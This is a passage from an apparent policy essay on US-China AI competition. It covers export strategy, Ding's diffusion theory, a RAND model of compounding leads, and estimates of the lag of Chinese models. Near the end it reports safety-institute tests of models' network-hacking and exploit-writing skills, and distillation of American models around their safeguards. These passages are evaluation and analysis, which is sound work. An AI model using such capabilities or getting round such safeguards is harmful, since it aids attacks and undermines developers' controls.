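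GPPi expected Brazil and Indonesia to be among the programme's main targets, but export controls now complicate sales to both. In the same week that Commerce named the 33 consortia, another part of the department issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which requires a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, for fear that they will end up in Chinese hands. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if they report what they ship to their own operations in those countries. The rule may make the programme more attractive, since exporters who need a licence benefit more from faster licensing.

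### The Chinese version

Chinese developers offer AI models that are free to download. A start-up in Nairobi can train one further on Swahili and sell the result without asking the developer for permission. In return, the developer may gain users who know its technology and might later buy its cloud services. Other people get Chinese AI with their phones. In 2025 Transsion, which sells more smartphones in Africa than any other company, began to build models from DeepSeek and Alibaba into its phones. The America First Policy Institute calls this a serious setback for American exports, although a phone's owner can ignore the built-in assistant or install another.

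The Chinese government adds infrastructure, training and diplomacy. Since 2015 it has supported digital projects abroad under the Digital Silk Road, part of its Belt and Road programme of foreign investment. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution, drafted by China, on helping developing countries build their ability to use AI. China has since launched the World AI Cooperation Organization, which its premier, Li Qiang, proposed in 2025. According to a study cited by the America First Policy Institute, AI cooperation featured in more than 10 percent of Chinese embassies' announcements in 2025, up from 2 percent in 2022.

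Xi Jinping made the most recent large offer on 13 September 2026, at the New Delhi summit of BRICS, a group of eleven emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. According to Xinhua's *Full text of Chinese President Xi Jinping's speech at Session II* (2026), he said China would help establish an open-source AI community for the group, support joint work on large language models, and run seminars and training courses. (Euronews' *China's Xi Jinping proposes BRICS 'open-source AI zone'* (2026) calls the community a "zone".) He also proposed a shared cloud platform, help building smart factories, and an alliance to train engineers whose qualifications every member would recognise. He gave no budget or dates for any of these proposals.

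Xi called the AI proposal "open source and inclusive", and spoke of technology lighting the way to "shared prosperity". Chinese officials generally present such programmes as a way to share access to AI and close the gap between rich and poor countries. Critics in Washington describe the same programmes as a way to make other countries dependent. The America First Policy Institute says China uses economic ties of this kind to build soft power and export authoritarianism. *China's AI push to the Global South*, published in a Beijing business school's magazine, falls somewhere between these views. It called the BRICS proposal another step in China's effort to become a leading force in how the world develops and governs AI.

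These descriptions can all be true at once. A clinic that could not afford an American model is better off with a free Chinese one, whatever Beijing hopes to gain. But the parts of Xi's offer differ in how much dependence they could create. China cannot take back a model the clinic has downloaded, but whoever runs a cloud platform can raise its price or shut it off. Xi also offered to help write "standards and norms" for the smart factories, and the owner of a factory built to Chinese specifications may find it easier to keep buying Chinese machines. American officials are poorly placed to object to this method, since Trump's order is also meant to spread American standards.

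China's offer also depends on its labs continuing to publish good models. *Xi pitches open-source AI to BRICS as Beijing weighs curbs* (Stan, 2026) reported on the day of the speech that Beijing was considering restrictions on the country's own models. If Beijing kept the best models at home, the BRICS countries would be building a community around weaker ones.

### Where the chain might break

Supplying AI models to the world does not always bring in income, since the companies that host a free model can keep the revenue from it. China could still gain influence by supplying free models, but someone has to keep funding the development of new ones.

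Selling a complete package may also discourage the developers that the argument relies on. *Promoting the Stack* points out that when a supplier provides everything from chips to applications, it leaves little for others to build. In the Corvian example, the hospitals were tied to Corvia largely by a scheduling program that a local firm had written. If Corvia had supplied that program too, the local firm might never have existed.

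People disagree most about how hard it is to switch suppliers, which probably differs between models and chips. Sunflower's Ugandan developer has swapped an Alibaba model for a Google one in its newer work. A government that has just filled a data centre with one company's chips cannot switch as easily. If models are easy to replace and chips are not, model downloads are a poor measure of lasting advantage, and Nvidia's customers matter more than Alibaba's.

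A customer who cannot leave may still not do what the supplier wants. To turn dependence into influence, the supplier's government must be able to cut off the supply or credibly threaten to, and doing so costs its own companies sales and frightens their other customers. Denying influence to a rival is easier. If Kenya buys an American system instead of a Chinese one, Beijing does not gain any hold the Chinese system would have given it, even if Washington never asks Kenya for anything. But this works only where the buyer would otherwise have chosen China. Under the call for proposals, the case for a package is therefore generally stronger where American help could sway a buyer choosing between American and Chinese technology. One sale also does not shut China out permanently, since a customer with its own data centre could download a Chinese model the following week unless its contract forbade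 it.

Customers can also see that dependence gives a supplier leverage, and a supplier that talks openly about dominance gives them more reason to keep a second one. In 2026 Washington temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models, and GPPi reports growing urgency in Europe about depending less on American technology. It warns that the United States might use access to AI as a bargaining chip in trade talks, and advises European governments to decide which dependencies to accept and which to reduce.

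## The case that use at home decides

Belmar, the invented country that uses AI everywhere but neither develops nor exports it, loses both of the contests described so far. But if AI makes Belmar's workers much more productive than anyone else's, the country will eventually be able to afford more research and more missiles than a rival of the same size.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes the historical case for this view in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that technological revolutions favour the great power that spreads a new technology most widely through its own economy, even if other countries invented it or export more of it.

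### Ding's theory and its rival

Ding argues against what he calls leading-sector theory, which holds that a country rises by dominating innovation in a new, fast-growing industry. Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner's summary that great powers became hegemons through "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors". A government that believes this will try to train brilliant scientists and stop their discoveries from leaking abroad. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding* (2024), Ding says this thinking underlies American controls on exports of advanced AI chips.

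Ding's own theory is about general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, have uses in most industries and work together with other inventions. The usual examples are the steam engine, electricity and the computer. Ding counts AI as one but not electric vehicles, because AI is changing how companies make electric vehicles, but electric vehicles do little for AI.

| | Leading-sector theory | Ding's diffusion theory |
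|---|---|---|
| Where the technology has its main effect | In one or two new industries | In most of the economy |
| How long that takes | Almost no time | Often decades |
| What the winning country does best | Invents | Adopts |
| Which institutions matter most | Those that train the best experts and protect their inventions | Those that teach a large number of ordinary engineers to apply the technology |

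Electricity shows why adoption can take decades. Factories used to run all their machines from one big steam engine, through shafts and belts. Owners first replaced the engine with an electric motor and gained little, then later gave each group of machines its own motor. The large gains came only when every machine had its own motor, because owners could then rearrange the whole factory. In ECIPE's *How Embracing New Technologies Defines Great Powers*, a podcast interview, Ding says it took about four decades for the electric dynamo to raise productivity across the American economy.

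He thinks adoption separates countries more than invention does, because no country can keep to itself all the innovations in a field as broad as electricity or AI. He cites a 2015 study by Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal, which found that new technology was reaching the leading firms in other countries sooner than before, while the gap between each country's leading firms and the rest had grown. For example, a big bank in Warsaw might get a new tool soon after one in New York, while a small builder in either country waits years.

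Ding thinks it is "ordinary engineers, not heroic inventors, who matter most" in closing that gap. In a 2026 interview with the Swiss bank UBS, he describes such an engineer as a developer who can take an open-source model, train it further on an industry's data and show how a company could fit it into its work. He cares more about how many such people a country has than about how good the best ones are.

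### Britain, Germany and the United States

Ding thinks iron machinery mattered most to Britain's rise in the first industrial revolution, and that Britain spread it faster than other countries because more of its people understood applied mechanics. Many learned it outside universities, for example at evening lectures in mechanics' institutes. The familiar account emphasizes cotton mills and inventors such as James Watt, but Ding points out that France also produced many of the major breakthroughs. Some historians credit Britain's coal instead. Ding replies that the Dutch also had cheap coal by the time iron machinery took off, but used the machinery less.

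Ding's second test covers 1870 to 1913, when chemicals was the most scientific industry and Germany dominated it. Germany led the world in synthetic dyes, and the best American students went there for doctorates in chemistry. Yet the United States overtook Britain in productivity and Germany never did. American universities such as MIT had developed chemical engineering, a set of general methods that worked as well in an oil refinery or a food factory as in a dye works. American manufacturers also spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through many industries.

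The Soviet Union also fits the theory. By 1970 it spent a larger share of its national product on research and development than any other country, and it had launched the first satellite. But its smaller firms had little reason to adopt new technology, as Ding explains in The New Bazaar's *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024). He also cites statistical research in which signs of diffusion, such as the number of books published about a technology, predicted long-run productivity growth better than patents and research spending did.

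Three cases is still a small sample, and the United States won two of them. Anything else unusual about the country, such as its size or natural resources, might explain those two results just as well.

*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reviews Ding's book and raises other doubts. Drezner objects that the theory is of little use if people can identify a general-purpose technology only in hindsight. Ding answers that patents can give early signs, since inventors in many fields begin to use a technology's vocabulary.

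Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen wanted Ding to say in advance which training institutions work, instead of inferring it from who succeeded. Ding concedes that he doesn't. The institutions have ranged from night lectures to computer science degrees, and he says that only their purpose has stayed the same. That makes the part of his theory about institutions hard to test, but his claim that widespread use matters more than invention doesn't depend on that part.

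### Why Japan did not overtake the United States

Japan is a difficult case for anyone who measures national advantage by exports. In the 1980s its consumer electronics dominated world markets, and it was also strong in cars and semiconductors. By Ding's figures, Japanese productivity had risen from about 30 percent of the American level to within 5 percent of it. Prominent American thinkers and officials warned that Japan was about to take the lead, but its productivity growth stalled in the 1990s.

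Ding's best evidence compares industries by total factor productivity, which is how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and capital. Japan's grew about as fast as America's in the industries that made information technology, but fell far behind in those that used it heavily. Japan made excellent electronics, yet much of its service sector got less out of computers than American services did.

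Ding traces this partly to a shortage of software engineers. Japan's education ministry tried to control the software curriculum centrally, while each American university could adapt its own. The United States also attracted software engineers from around the world, while Japan's immigration rules kept most foreign engineers out.

David Kang, another reviewer, has a simpler explanation. He thinks Japan had too few people ever to match the American economy and was too comfortable to make the reforms it needed. Ding replies that Japan was a serious challenger, because in the early 1990s its output per person peaked at about 85 percent of America's and its total output reached 71 percent.

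The figures of 85 percent for output per person and 71 percent for total output cannot come from the same measure. Japan had about half as many people as the United States, so 85 percent of American output per person would give it only about 43 percent of total American output. The 71 percent figure is probably higher because the yen was strong at the time. Kang's point about size is therefore stronger than Ding's reply suggests.

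But a small population can't explain why Japan kept up in making information technology and fell behind in using it. Weak competition might explain it. Japan's electronics companies had to beat foreign rivals to sell abroad, while many of its service companies faced no such rivals and could put off improvements, including adopting computers. Whatever the reason, Ding is right that these service companies used the technology badly.

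Japan's experience is a warning against treating David Sacks's 80 percent of the world market as a definition of winning. A country can sell advanced technology all over the world while most of its own economy gains little from it. But the case for supplying the world also rests on buyers coming to depend on their supplier, and Japan is a poor test of that. The owner of a Japanese television could easily replace it with a Korean one, whereas a ministry whose programs run only on Corvian chips would have to rewrite them to switch suppliers.

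### The diffusion marathon

RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) applies similar reasoning to American policy. It expects a marathon in which countries compete to spread AI, and argues that the national security world is instead preparing for a sprint that one country will win within a few years by building AGI. It recommends that the United States adopt a national strategy for spreading AI.

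Ding has suggested several policies that would fit such a strategy. He would fully fund the workforce training in the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law better known for subsidising chip factories. The factories got more money and got it sooner, which he attributes to the lack of a powerful group lobbying for slightly better technical education for everyone. He would also give more support to community colleges, pay for internships jointly with industry, as Canada does, and admit more skilled immigrants. He accepts that some technology needs protection, but wants narrow restrictions.

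A country can also adopt AI badly. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a later RAND paper, describes the marathon as a contest to accumulate net benefits, meaning the gains from AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that adopted AI a little more slowly but coped better with its failures might then gain more overall. Fears about safety held back nuclear power, and Ding similarly worries that one notorious accident could damage public trust in AI and set back its use for years.

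### How much the United States and China use AI

People who agree that use at home decides national advantage still disagree about who is ahead. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) says China may already be years ahead in deploying AI at scale, and points to its factories, ports, power grids and hospitals. Ding thinks the United States is in a much stronger position. He says China has a "diffusion deficit", meaning it is much better at producing new technology than at spreading it.

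Part of Ding's evidence is a count of universities that could train ordinary AI engineers. He deliberately set a low bar, at least one researcher with a paper at a leading AI conference, and found 159 such universities in the United States and 29 in China. The count covers 2020 and 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, and conference papers are an indirect sign of how well a university teaches. Chinese businesses have been slower to digitise their records, according to Ding, and a firm will struggle to use AI on records that are still on paper. He adds that Chinese businesses have been slower to adopt cloud computing and are less willing to pay for AI subscriptions.

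He doubts that Beijing can fix this by decree. He argues that central planning works well for projects like high-speed rail, but that small firms adopt a general-purpose technology only when it suits them. The Stimson Center disagrees and counts top-down policy among China's strengths.

Surveys do not settle the question. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compares three surveys that give three different answers.

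| Survey | What it measured | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | Organisations using generative AI | 83% | 65% |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | Organisations using AI | 56% (Greater China) | 57% (North America) |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age people using AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |

The surveys disagree partly because they measured different things, but even one survey can favour either country. Microsoft's percentages put the United States well ahead, yet they imply about 150 million users in China and 58 million in the United States. The percentage is the better guide to how productive a country might become, while the number of users matters more to a company that wants customers and data.

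More recent American figures suggest that many people use AI but few rely on it. In Gallup's survey for the third quarter of 2026, 53 percent of American employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16 percent said they used it daily. Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December put the share of American businesses using AI at about a quarter, far below the 65 percent in the SAS survey two years earlier. American businesses have not been abandoning AI, so the two surveys must have covered different kinds of business or counted different kinds of use.

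In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published plans for its "AI Plus" initiative, which aims to put AI into most parts of the economy and public services. The plans set targets for AI agents, smart devices and similar applications to exceed 70 percent penetration in key areas by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Microsoft's independent figure of 15.4 percent, from three months later, cannot be compared directly with these targets because it counts people, including those outside the key areas.

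Officials could also meet such targets without changing much. Ding separates shallow adoption from intensive adoption, in which an organisation changes how it works. For example, he thinks it was a publicity stunt when Chinese hospitals announced that they had integrated DeepSeek's model. American companies can exaggerate their adoption too, so he gives surveys little weight.

China's clearest lead is in factory robots. It had about 2,027,000 in operation in 2024, against 394,000 in the United States. But China also has more than four times as many working-age people, so its lead per person is much smaller. Many factory robots also repeat fixed movements without any AI. The robots may still give China an advantage later if AI makes them more useful.

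CSIS also observes that a growing number of American companies use Chinese open-weight models, so China has contributed to American diffusion. This fits Ding's theory, because an American company that becomes more productive with a Chinese model still adds to American output. It is harder to reconcile with the view that the best or most popular models decide who wins.

### Whether AI will spread as slowly as electricity did

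Ding says the main objection he hears, especially from people in American national security, is that AI is unlike earlier general-purpose technologies. AI can help with AI research, whereas a steam engine could not design a better steam engine. An electric motor could not rearrange the factory around itself, but AI might do much of the work of its own adoption. An AI agent could clean up a company's records, rewrite its software and then teach the staff to use it. A country short of human engineers could rent AI agents instead, so its shortage would matter much less.

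The objection also has a military version. Ding describes his critics as imagining "an army of a hundred million programmers" that could carry out cyberattacks and give one country a decisive advantage. Such an army would not need to make the country's businesses more productive. Avaria lets only forty people use its AI, but they might be enough to disable Belmar's power stations. Ding's theory concerns productivity, and he relies on the historical pattern that countries become economic leaders first and turn their wealth into military power later. A country that could gain military power from AI without first becoming an economic leader would break that pattern.

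Ding doesn't claim to have refuted any of this. "We're all just kind of monkeys throwing darts at the wall," he told The New Bazaar in December 2024. He makes predictions by asking what AI resembles and how similar technologies spread, while his critics reason from what they see in the leading laboratories. He thinks policymakers should hear both. Even if AI systems improve themselves, he expects that people will still have to monitor and deploy them, and that organisations will have to change how they work. He grants that technologies now spread somewhat faster than before, but says computers still took decades to raise productivity.

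In 2025, Wei and Solingen raised a form of the objection with him, asking whether AI might be unique because its ability to replicate itself could drive its spread. He did not address this question in his published response.

The research part of the objection has since become stronger, if Amodei is right that AI has begun to speed up its own development. Ding's reply is more convincing about adoption. Even if an AI finished a year's research in a week, a hospital's board would not meet more often, and its doctors would be no more willing to give up work they enjoy. But adoption was slow in the past partly because few people knew how to do it, and AI could remove that obstacle. Software companies might then change within months while hospitals still took decades. Ding's reply does not work against the military version of the objection, because a government could use a cyberweapon without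 reorganising the economy.

### What would change each side's mind

Ding is easier to prove wrong than most people in this debate because he has given a date. He traces the current kind of AI to 2012, when the program AlexNet beat older methods at recognising images, and he does not expect a huge effect on productivity before 2030, even in the country that adopts AI first. A large jump in productivity before then would show he was wrong about the timing. It would be more damaging to his theory if the biggest gains came in firms that had neither retrained their staff nor changed how they worked, or if a country that hardly used AI at home gained power over others with a single system.

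The case for reaching transformative capability first would weaken if AI took over most research in the leading laboratories while the rest of the economy barely changed. It would also weaken if firms in other countries gained just as much from models a few months older, since the lead would then be worth little outside the laboratory. The case for supplying the world would be in doubt if the biggest exporter's AI companies thrived while its industries that used AI stagnated, as happened with computers in Japan. Supporters would then need to show that the exports had brought influence instead.

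Ding looks for earlier signs in job advertisements for AI engineers in different industries and in the number of tokens each industry uses. Both measures can mislead. He admits that people may use tokens wastefully or for fun. And if AI does become able to install itself, companies might advertise for fewer engineers just as adoption was speeding up. Comparing industries that make a technology with industries that use it, as he did for Japan, would be a better test, but the productivity figures may take years to show a difference.

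## Does an early lead grow or fade?

Aschenbrenner expects a lead of months to become unbeatable. Ding expects rivals to catch up with almost any invention, so that gaps between countries come mainly from how well they use it. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, RAND economist Sytsma (2026) built a mathematical model in which an early lead can grow or fade depending on a handful of numbers, and nobody has measured some of the most important ones.

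Sytsma asks when a first-mover advantage becomes a decisive economic advantage. A first-mover advantage is a temporary lead gained by getting somewhere before rivals. It becomes decisive when feedback makes an early economic lead grow until the follower cannot restore the balance. The advantage is in income, and Sytsma leaves open whether a country could use it to coerce others.

### Four numbers

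The model has a leader and a follower, each either a country or a group of allies. The three main gaps between them are in technology (how good their AI is), deployment (how widely their economies use it) and hardware (how many chips and data centres they have to run it on). A lead in technology or deployment makes the leader richer. Each gap is a logarithm, so 0 means the two sides are level, 0.1 means the leader is about 10 percent ahead, and 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much as the follower.

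The leader begins with a head start of between three months and two years. Once that has faded, and as long as hardware is plentiful, two equations decide what happens to the lead:

*yearly change in the technology gap* = λx × *technology gap* + β × *deployment gap*

*yearly change in the deployment gap* = ρ × *technology gap* + λz × *deployment gap*

The four symbols stand for these effects:

- **λx (lambda-x)** is the effect of the technology gap on its own growth. If it is negative, the gap shrinks as the follower learns and copies. A value of −0.14 would close half the gap in about five years. If λx is positive, the gap feeds itself, because the leader uses its better AI to build still better AI. This is how the model represents an intelligence explosion.
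- **λz (lambda-z)** is the same thing for deployment. It is always negative in the simulations, because a leader eventually runs out of places to put AI and the follower imitates what worked.
- **β (beta)** is learning from deployment. A developer whose AI works in ten thousand hospitals finds out more about its faults than one whose AI works in ten.
- **ρ (rho)** is the effect of quality on deployment. More firms adopt AI when it gets cheaper and makes fewer mistakes.

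If both lambdas are negative, each gap would close on its own. The lead can still grow, because better technology and wider use reinforce each other. This happens when β × ρ, the strength of that feedback loop, is greater than λx × λz, the strength of the forces closing the gaps.

If λx is positive, the lead grows whatever the other three numbers are. Avaria lets only forty people use its AI, so it learns almost nothing from use and would need a positive λx to stay ahead.

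### A lead that fades and a lead that grows

Sytsma gives sample values for several possible futures. In his "scaling wall" future, leads decay quickly and developers learn little from use. In the "development flywheel", leads decay almost as quickly, but developers learn a great deal from use.

| | Scaling wall | Development flywheel |
|---|---|---|
| λx | −0.25 | −0.2 |
| λz | −0.25 | −0.2 |
| β | 0.05 | 0.9 |
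| ρ | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| β × ρ | 0.005 | 0.81 |
| λx × λz | 0.0625 | 0.04 |
| What happens to the lead | It fades | It grows |

Suppose the leader is about 10 percent ahead in both technology and deployment, so both gaps are 0.1. At the scaling wall, the follower's catch-up narrows the technology gap by 0.025 a year and learning widens it by only 0.005, so the gap shrinks. In the flywheel case, catch-up narrows it by 0.02 a year and learning widens it by 0.09. Both gaps reach about 0.2 after one year and about 0.4 after two. If hardware never ran short, the leader would be more than twenty times ahead in both technology and deployment after five years.

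The follower catches up at nearly the same natural speed in both cases. The cases differ in β and ρ, and there is no good evidence about either. Sytsma let both range from 0 to 1 because he had no historical basis for narrowing the range. A reader who thinks 0.9 is absurdly high can reject the flywheel case without disputing the algebra.

### When hardware is scarce

A leader with good AI but too few chips cannot deploy that AI as widely as it would like. The deployment equation then has another term that pulls deployment back towards what the hardware allows. This sometimes helps the follower.

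But a leader that is already richer can buy more chips. It can then deploy more AI, learn from that, improve its technology, and earn more to spend on chips. The model therefore includes a fifth number, μ (mu), which is how strongly an income gap widens the hardware gap. Its range corresponds to a country spending between 0.3 and 10 percent of its national output on AI infrastructure each year. The low end is roughly what the world now spends on cloud computing, and the high end would be spending on a wartime scale.

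The hardware gap also tends to close by itself, at a rate λh. If investment responds quickly and hardware stays scarce, the lead grows when β × μ is greater than λx × (λh + μ). In the development flywheel case, μ is 0.1 and λh is −0.2, so the first product is 0.09 and the second is 0.02. The lead still grows, but the gaps take about four and a half years to double instead of one.

A shortage of hardware can also stop a lead from growing. In a case Sytsma calls the "stable gap", all three lambdas are −0.15, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05. The lead would grow if hardware were plentiful, since 0.08 is greater than 0.0225, but it does not grow when hardware is scarce, since 0.01 is less than 0.015. Two countries with the same AI and the same habits could therefore move further apart or stay close together, depending on how many chips the world can make.

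### What the simulations found

Since nobody knows the right values, Sytsma drew them at random and ran the model 4,000 times, for 20 simulated years each. In about 20 percent of the runs, the two sides converged. In 2,024 runs, about half, the leader ended up with at least a hundred times the follower's income, which would require its economy to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year for 20 years. In the remaining runs, the lead was growing, but after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer, so an advantage can be "decisive" in this sense and still be hard to notice for decades.

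Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 included an intelligence explosion. In another 80, the gap came from reinvestment in hardware, and in only 2 did it come from the deployment flywheel alone. The flywheel rarely produces a gap that large by itself because a leader that keeps deploying more AI usually runs short of chips, after which reinvestment takes over.

These shares are not forecasts, and Sytsma does not present them as such. He drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62 percent of the draws assumed that progress in AI reinforces itself. It would be circular to conclude from the results that an intelligence explosion is the most likely route to dominance.

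Setting those draws aside leaves roughly 1,500 runs. More than half of them converged, and only 82, or about one in eighteen, reached a hundredfold gap. For someone who doubts that AI can drive its own improvement, the model therefore implies that a lead will usually fade or grow slowly, unless the other ranges are badly wrong too.

The upper limit of 0.50 also depends on how easily followers can copy. Sytsma derived it from an estimate that improvements in AI software are worth a doubling of computing power every six months. He assumed that automated research would make these improvements four times as fast, that half of the improvement would count towards the technology gap, and that followers would copy all but a quarter of the leader's extra progress. If they copied all but a tenth, the limit would be about 0.2.

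A longer head start makes a growing lead grow sooner, but it does not prevent other leads from fading. When investment responded quickly, extending the head start from three months to two years raised the share of runs with a hundredfold gap from 46 to 62 percent but hardly changed the share that converged.

### What a follower could do about it

Sytsma also took the runs that reached a hundredfold gap and tested two policies the follower could adopt when the leader was five times as rich. Under "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and the supplies needed to build more infrastructure. Under "ecosystem containment", the follower uses standards, purchasing rules and lists of trusted suppliers to limit where the leader's AI spreads, including its sales in third countries.

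| Policy, at medium strength | Hundredfold gap averted, with an intelligence explosion | Hundredfold gap averted, without one |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Ecosystem containment | 0.6% | 14.5% |

Neither policy does much to limit the gap during an intelligence explosion. Medium denial lowers λx by 0.04, so a λx of 0.3 becomes 0.26 and the gap remains self-reinforcing. Strong denial prevents the hundredfold gap about a quarter of the time if the follower starts early, and about 12 percent of the time if it waits for the fivefold gap. Without an explosion, medium denial usually works even if the follower waits for the fivefold gap, because it weakens several links in the reinvestment loop.

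The table's comparison of the two policies is less informative than it looks. Sytsma assumed that medium denial would cut learning from deployment by 20 percent and that containment would cut it by 10 percent, and only denial acts directly on technology and hardware. Containment does worse partly because he assumed it had fewer and smaller effects. The results without an explosion also come from only about 80 runs.

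In these simulations the follower tries to hold back the leader, so they don't test American controls on chip exports to China. The nearest real example is China's restriction of critical minerals in 2025. In the model, an American policy that slows China would instead make an American lead fade more slowly.

### Customers abroad

The model leaves out trade, so each side deploys AI only in its own economy. This makes it more useful for comparing the value of reaching a capability first with that of using it at home than for estimating the value of supplying the world. Containment's poor results in the model do not show that foreign markets are unimportant, because the model treats the loss of third-country sales only as a modest reduction in learning and deployment.

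Foreign customers could strengthen a lead if the developer spends their payments on chips and learns from their use how to improve its models. A closed model can provide both benefits, because the developer collects a fee and, if its contracts allow, may see how customers use the model.

A free download may bring the developer neither income nor data to learn from, since a bank that runs an open-weight model on its own machines need not pay the developer or share any data. The developer may still benefit indirectly, through later sales of cloud services or through improved versions of the model that programmers publish. But rivals can study those versions too, and an improvement that everyone gets does not widen the developer's lead. Sytsma does not address free downloads, and evidence of how much income or learning they return could strengthen the case for China's strategy.

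The model may also overstate what Belmar gains from using foreign AI everywhere. It would count everything learned about AI in Belmar's clinics and bus depots as Belmar's gain, but the foreign company that supplies the AI might learn most of it. A country that leads in deployment could then be improving a foreign company's technology.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had been American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. In the spring of 2026, CAISI tested China's DeepSeek V4 Pro and estimated that it was about eight months behind.

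Other estimates from 2026 are shorter. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so this is a rough guide to the gap between the countries. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported in July that Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had found leading open-weight models to be four to seven months behind on hacking tasks.

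| Measurement | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, from 2023 | Best Chinese and American models | 7 months on average |
| CAISI, spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, from January 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models | 4 months on average |
| UK AISI, mid-2026 | Open-weight and closed models, on hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and the best public closed models | About 3 months |

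Each row of the table uses different tests or compares different models, so the rows do not form a single series. The clearest evidence that the gap has narrowed comes from UK AISI, which measured a lag of six to ten months on the same kind of task through most of 2025.

Some analysts measure the gap between US and Chinese models in test scores. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October it was about 3 percent, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in the state-owned China Daily. Such percentages can mislead because two good models will score close together on a test with a maximum score, even if one is much better at harder work.

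Which model leads depends heavily on the task. Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat American models at front-end coding in July, but it trailed the best of them when the British and American institutes tested its hacking skills. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In another test, the models had to turn flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. The best American models managed to run any code they chose in 20 of 41 attempts on average, and Kimi K3 never did.

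So Kimi K3 matched the frontier at designing web pages but was well behind it at breaking into computers. Hacking ability matters more to anyone who fears that a short lead could be dangerous. Kimi K3 could still do harm, since it took over the whole network in one of its ten attempts.

### Copying the leader

Distillation, or training a model on a better model's answers, lets a follower skip much of the trial and error. A company needs fewer chips to copy a skill than to discover it, so distillation could undercut American chip restrictions, as Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (November 2026) pointed out.

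American companies and officials say Chinese laboratories depend on distillation. Anthropic repeated the charge in July, according to *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026). Kratsios, the White House adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that the model's weak hacking results support the accusation. One possible reason is that the public versions of American models have safeguards against helping with cyberattacks, so a laboratory distilling them would get few good answers about hacking to train on. This evidence is only circumstantial, because a laboratory that trained its model without distillation might also have neglected hacking.

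Better evidence comes from what happened when American companies made copying harder. Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026 but missed the date. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a person familiar with the matter partly blamed more effective safeguards against distillation, and said the American rule of 19 November on chips in foreign data centres could delay the model until early 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its foreign computing power. The next day, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a lag of up to nine months.

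These reports rely on anonymous sources, and a company that has missed a deadline has reason to blame somebody else. Z.AI also partly worked around the problem by releasing GLM-5.4, a smaller model built on an existing one. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 perform like models about three or four times its size.

In the model, distillation makes λx more negative. Blocking it would make an American lead fade more slowly, and would also make a growing lead more likely, because a weaker loop could overcome the forces that shrink it. If λz is −0.25 and λx rises from −0.25 to −0.1, the lead grows once β × ρ exceeds 0.025 instead of 0.0625. But blocking distillation cannot by itself make λx positive, which would require better AI to speed up the development of AI.

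A laboratory that relied on distillation alone would also have trouble overtaking the one it copied. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates China's home-grown capabilities, which come from its own chips, researchers and data, from those it derives from the United States through means such as distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and the use of American models as research tools. Two followers could both be three months behind today, but if the leader slowed down, the one with home-grown capabilities could pass it, while the one that had been copying would soon run out of new things to copy.

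Stealing a model's weights differs from distillation because the thief gets the whole model at once, including skills the developer never offers to the public. In the economic model, the technology gap would suddenly fall to almost nothing. The hardware gap would remain, so a thief with few chips could run fewer copies of the stolen model than its owner. Sytsma's essay, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, similarly argues that cheaper ways of building models can close a gap in capability without closing the gaps in deployment and infrastructure.

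### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The sign of λx matters more than anything else in the model, and there is now some evidence about it. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, sent staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. METR concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on tasks with clear instructions.

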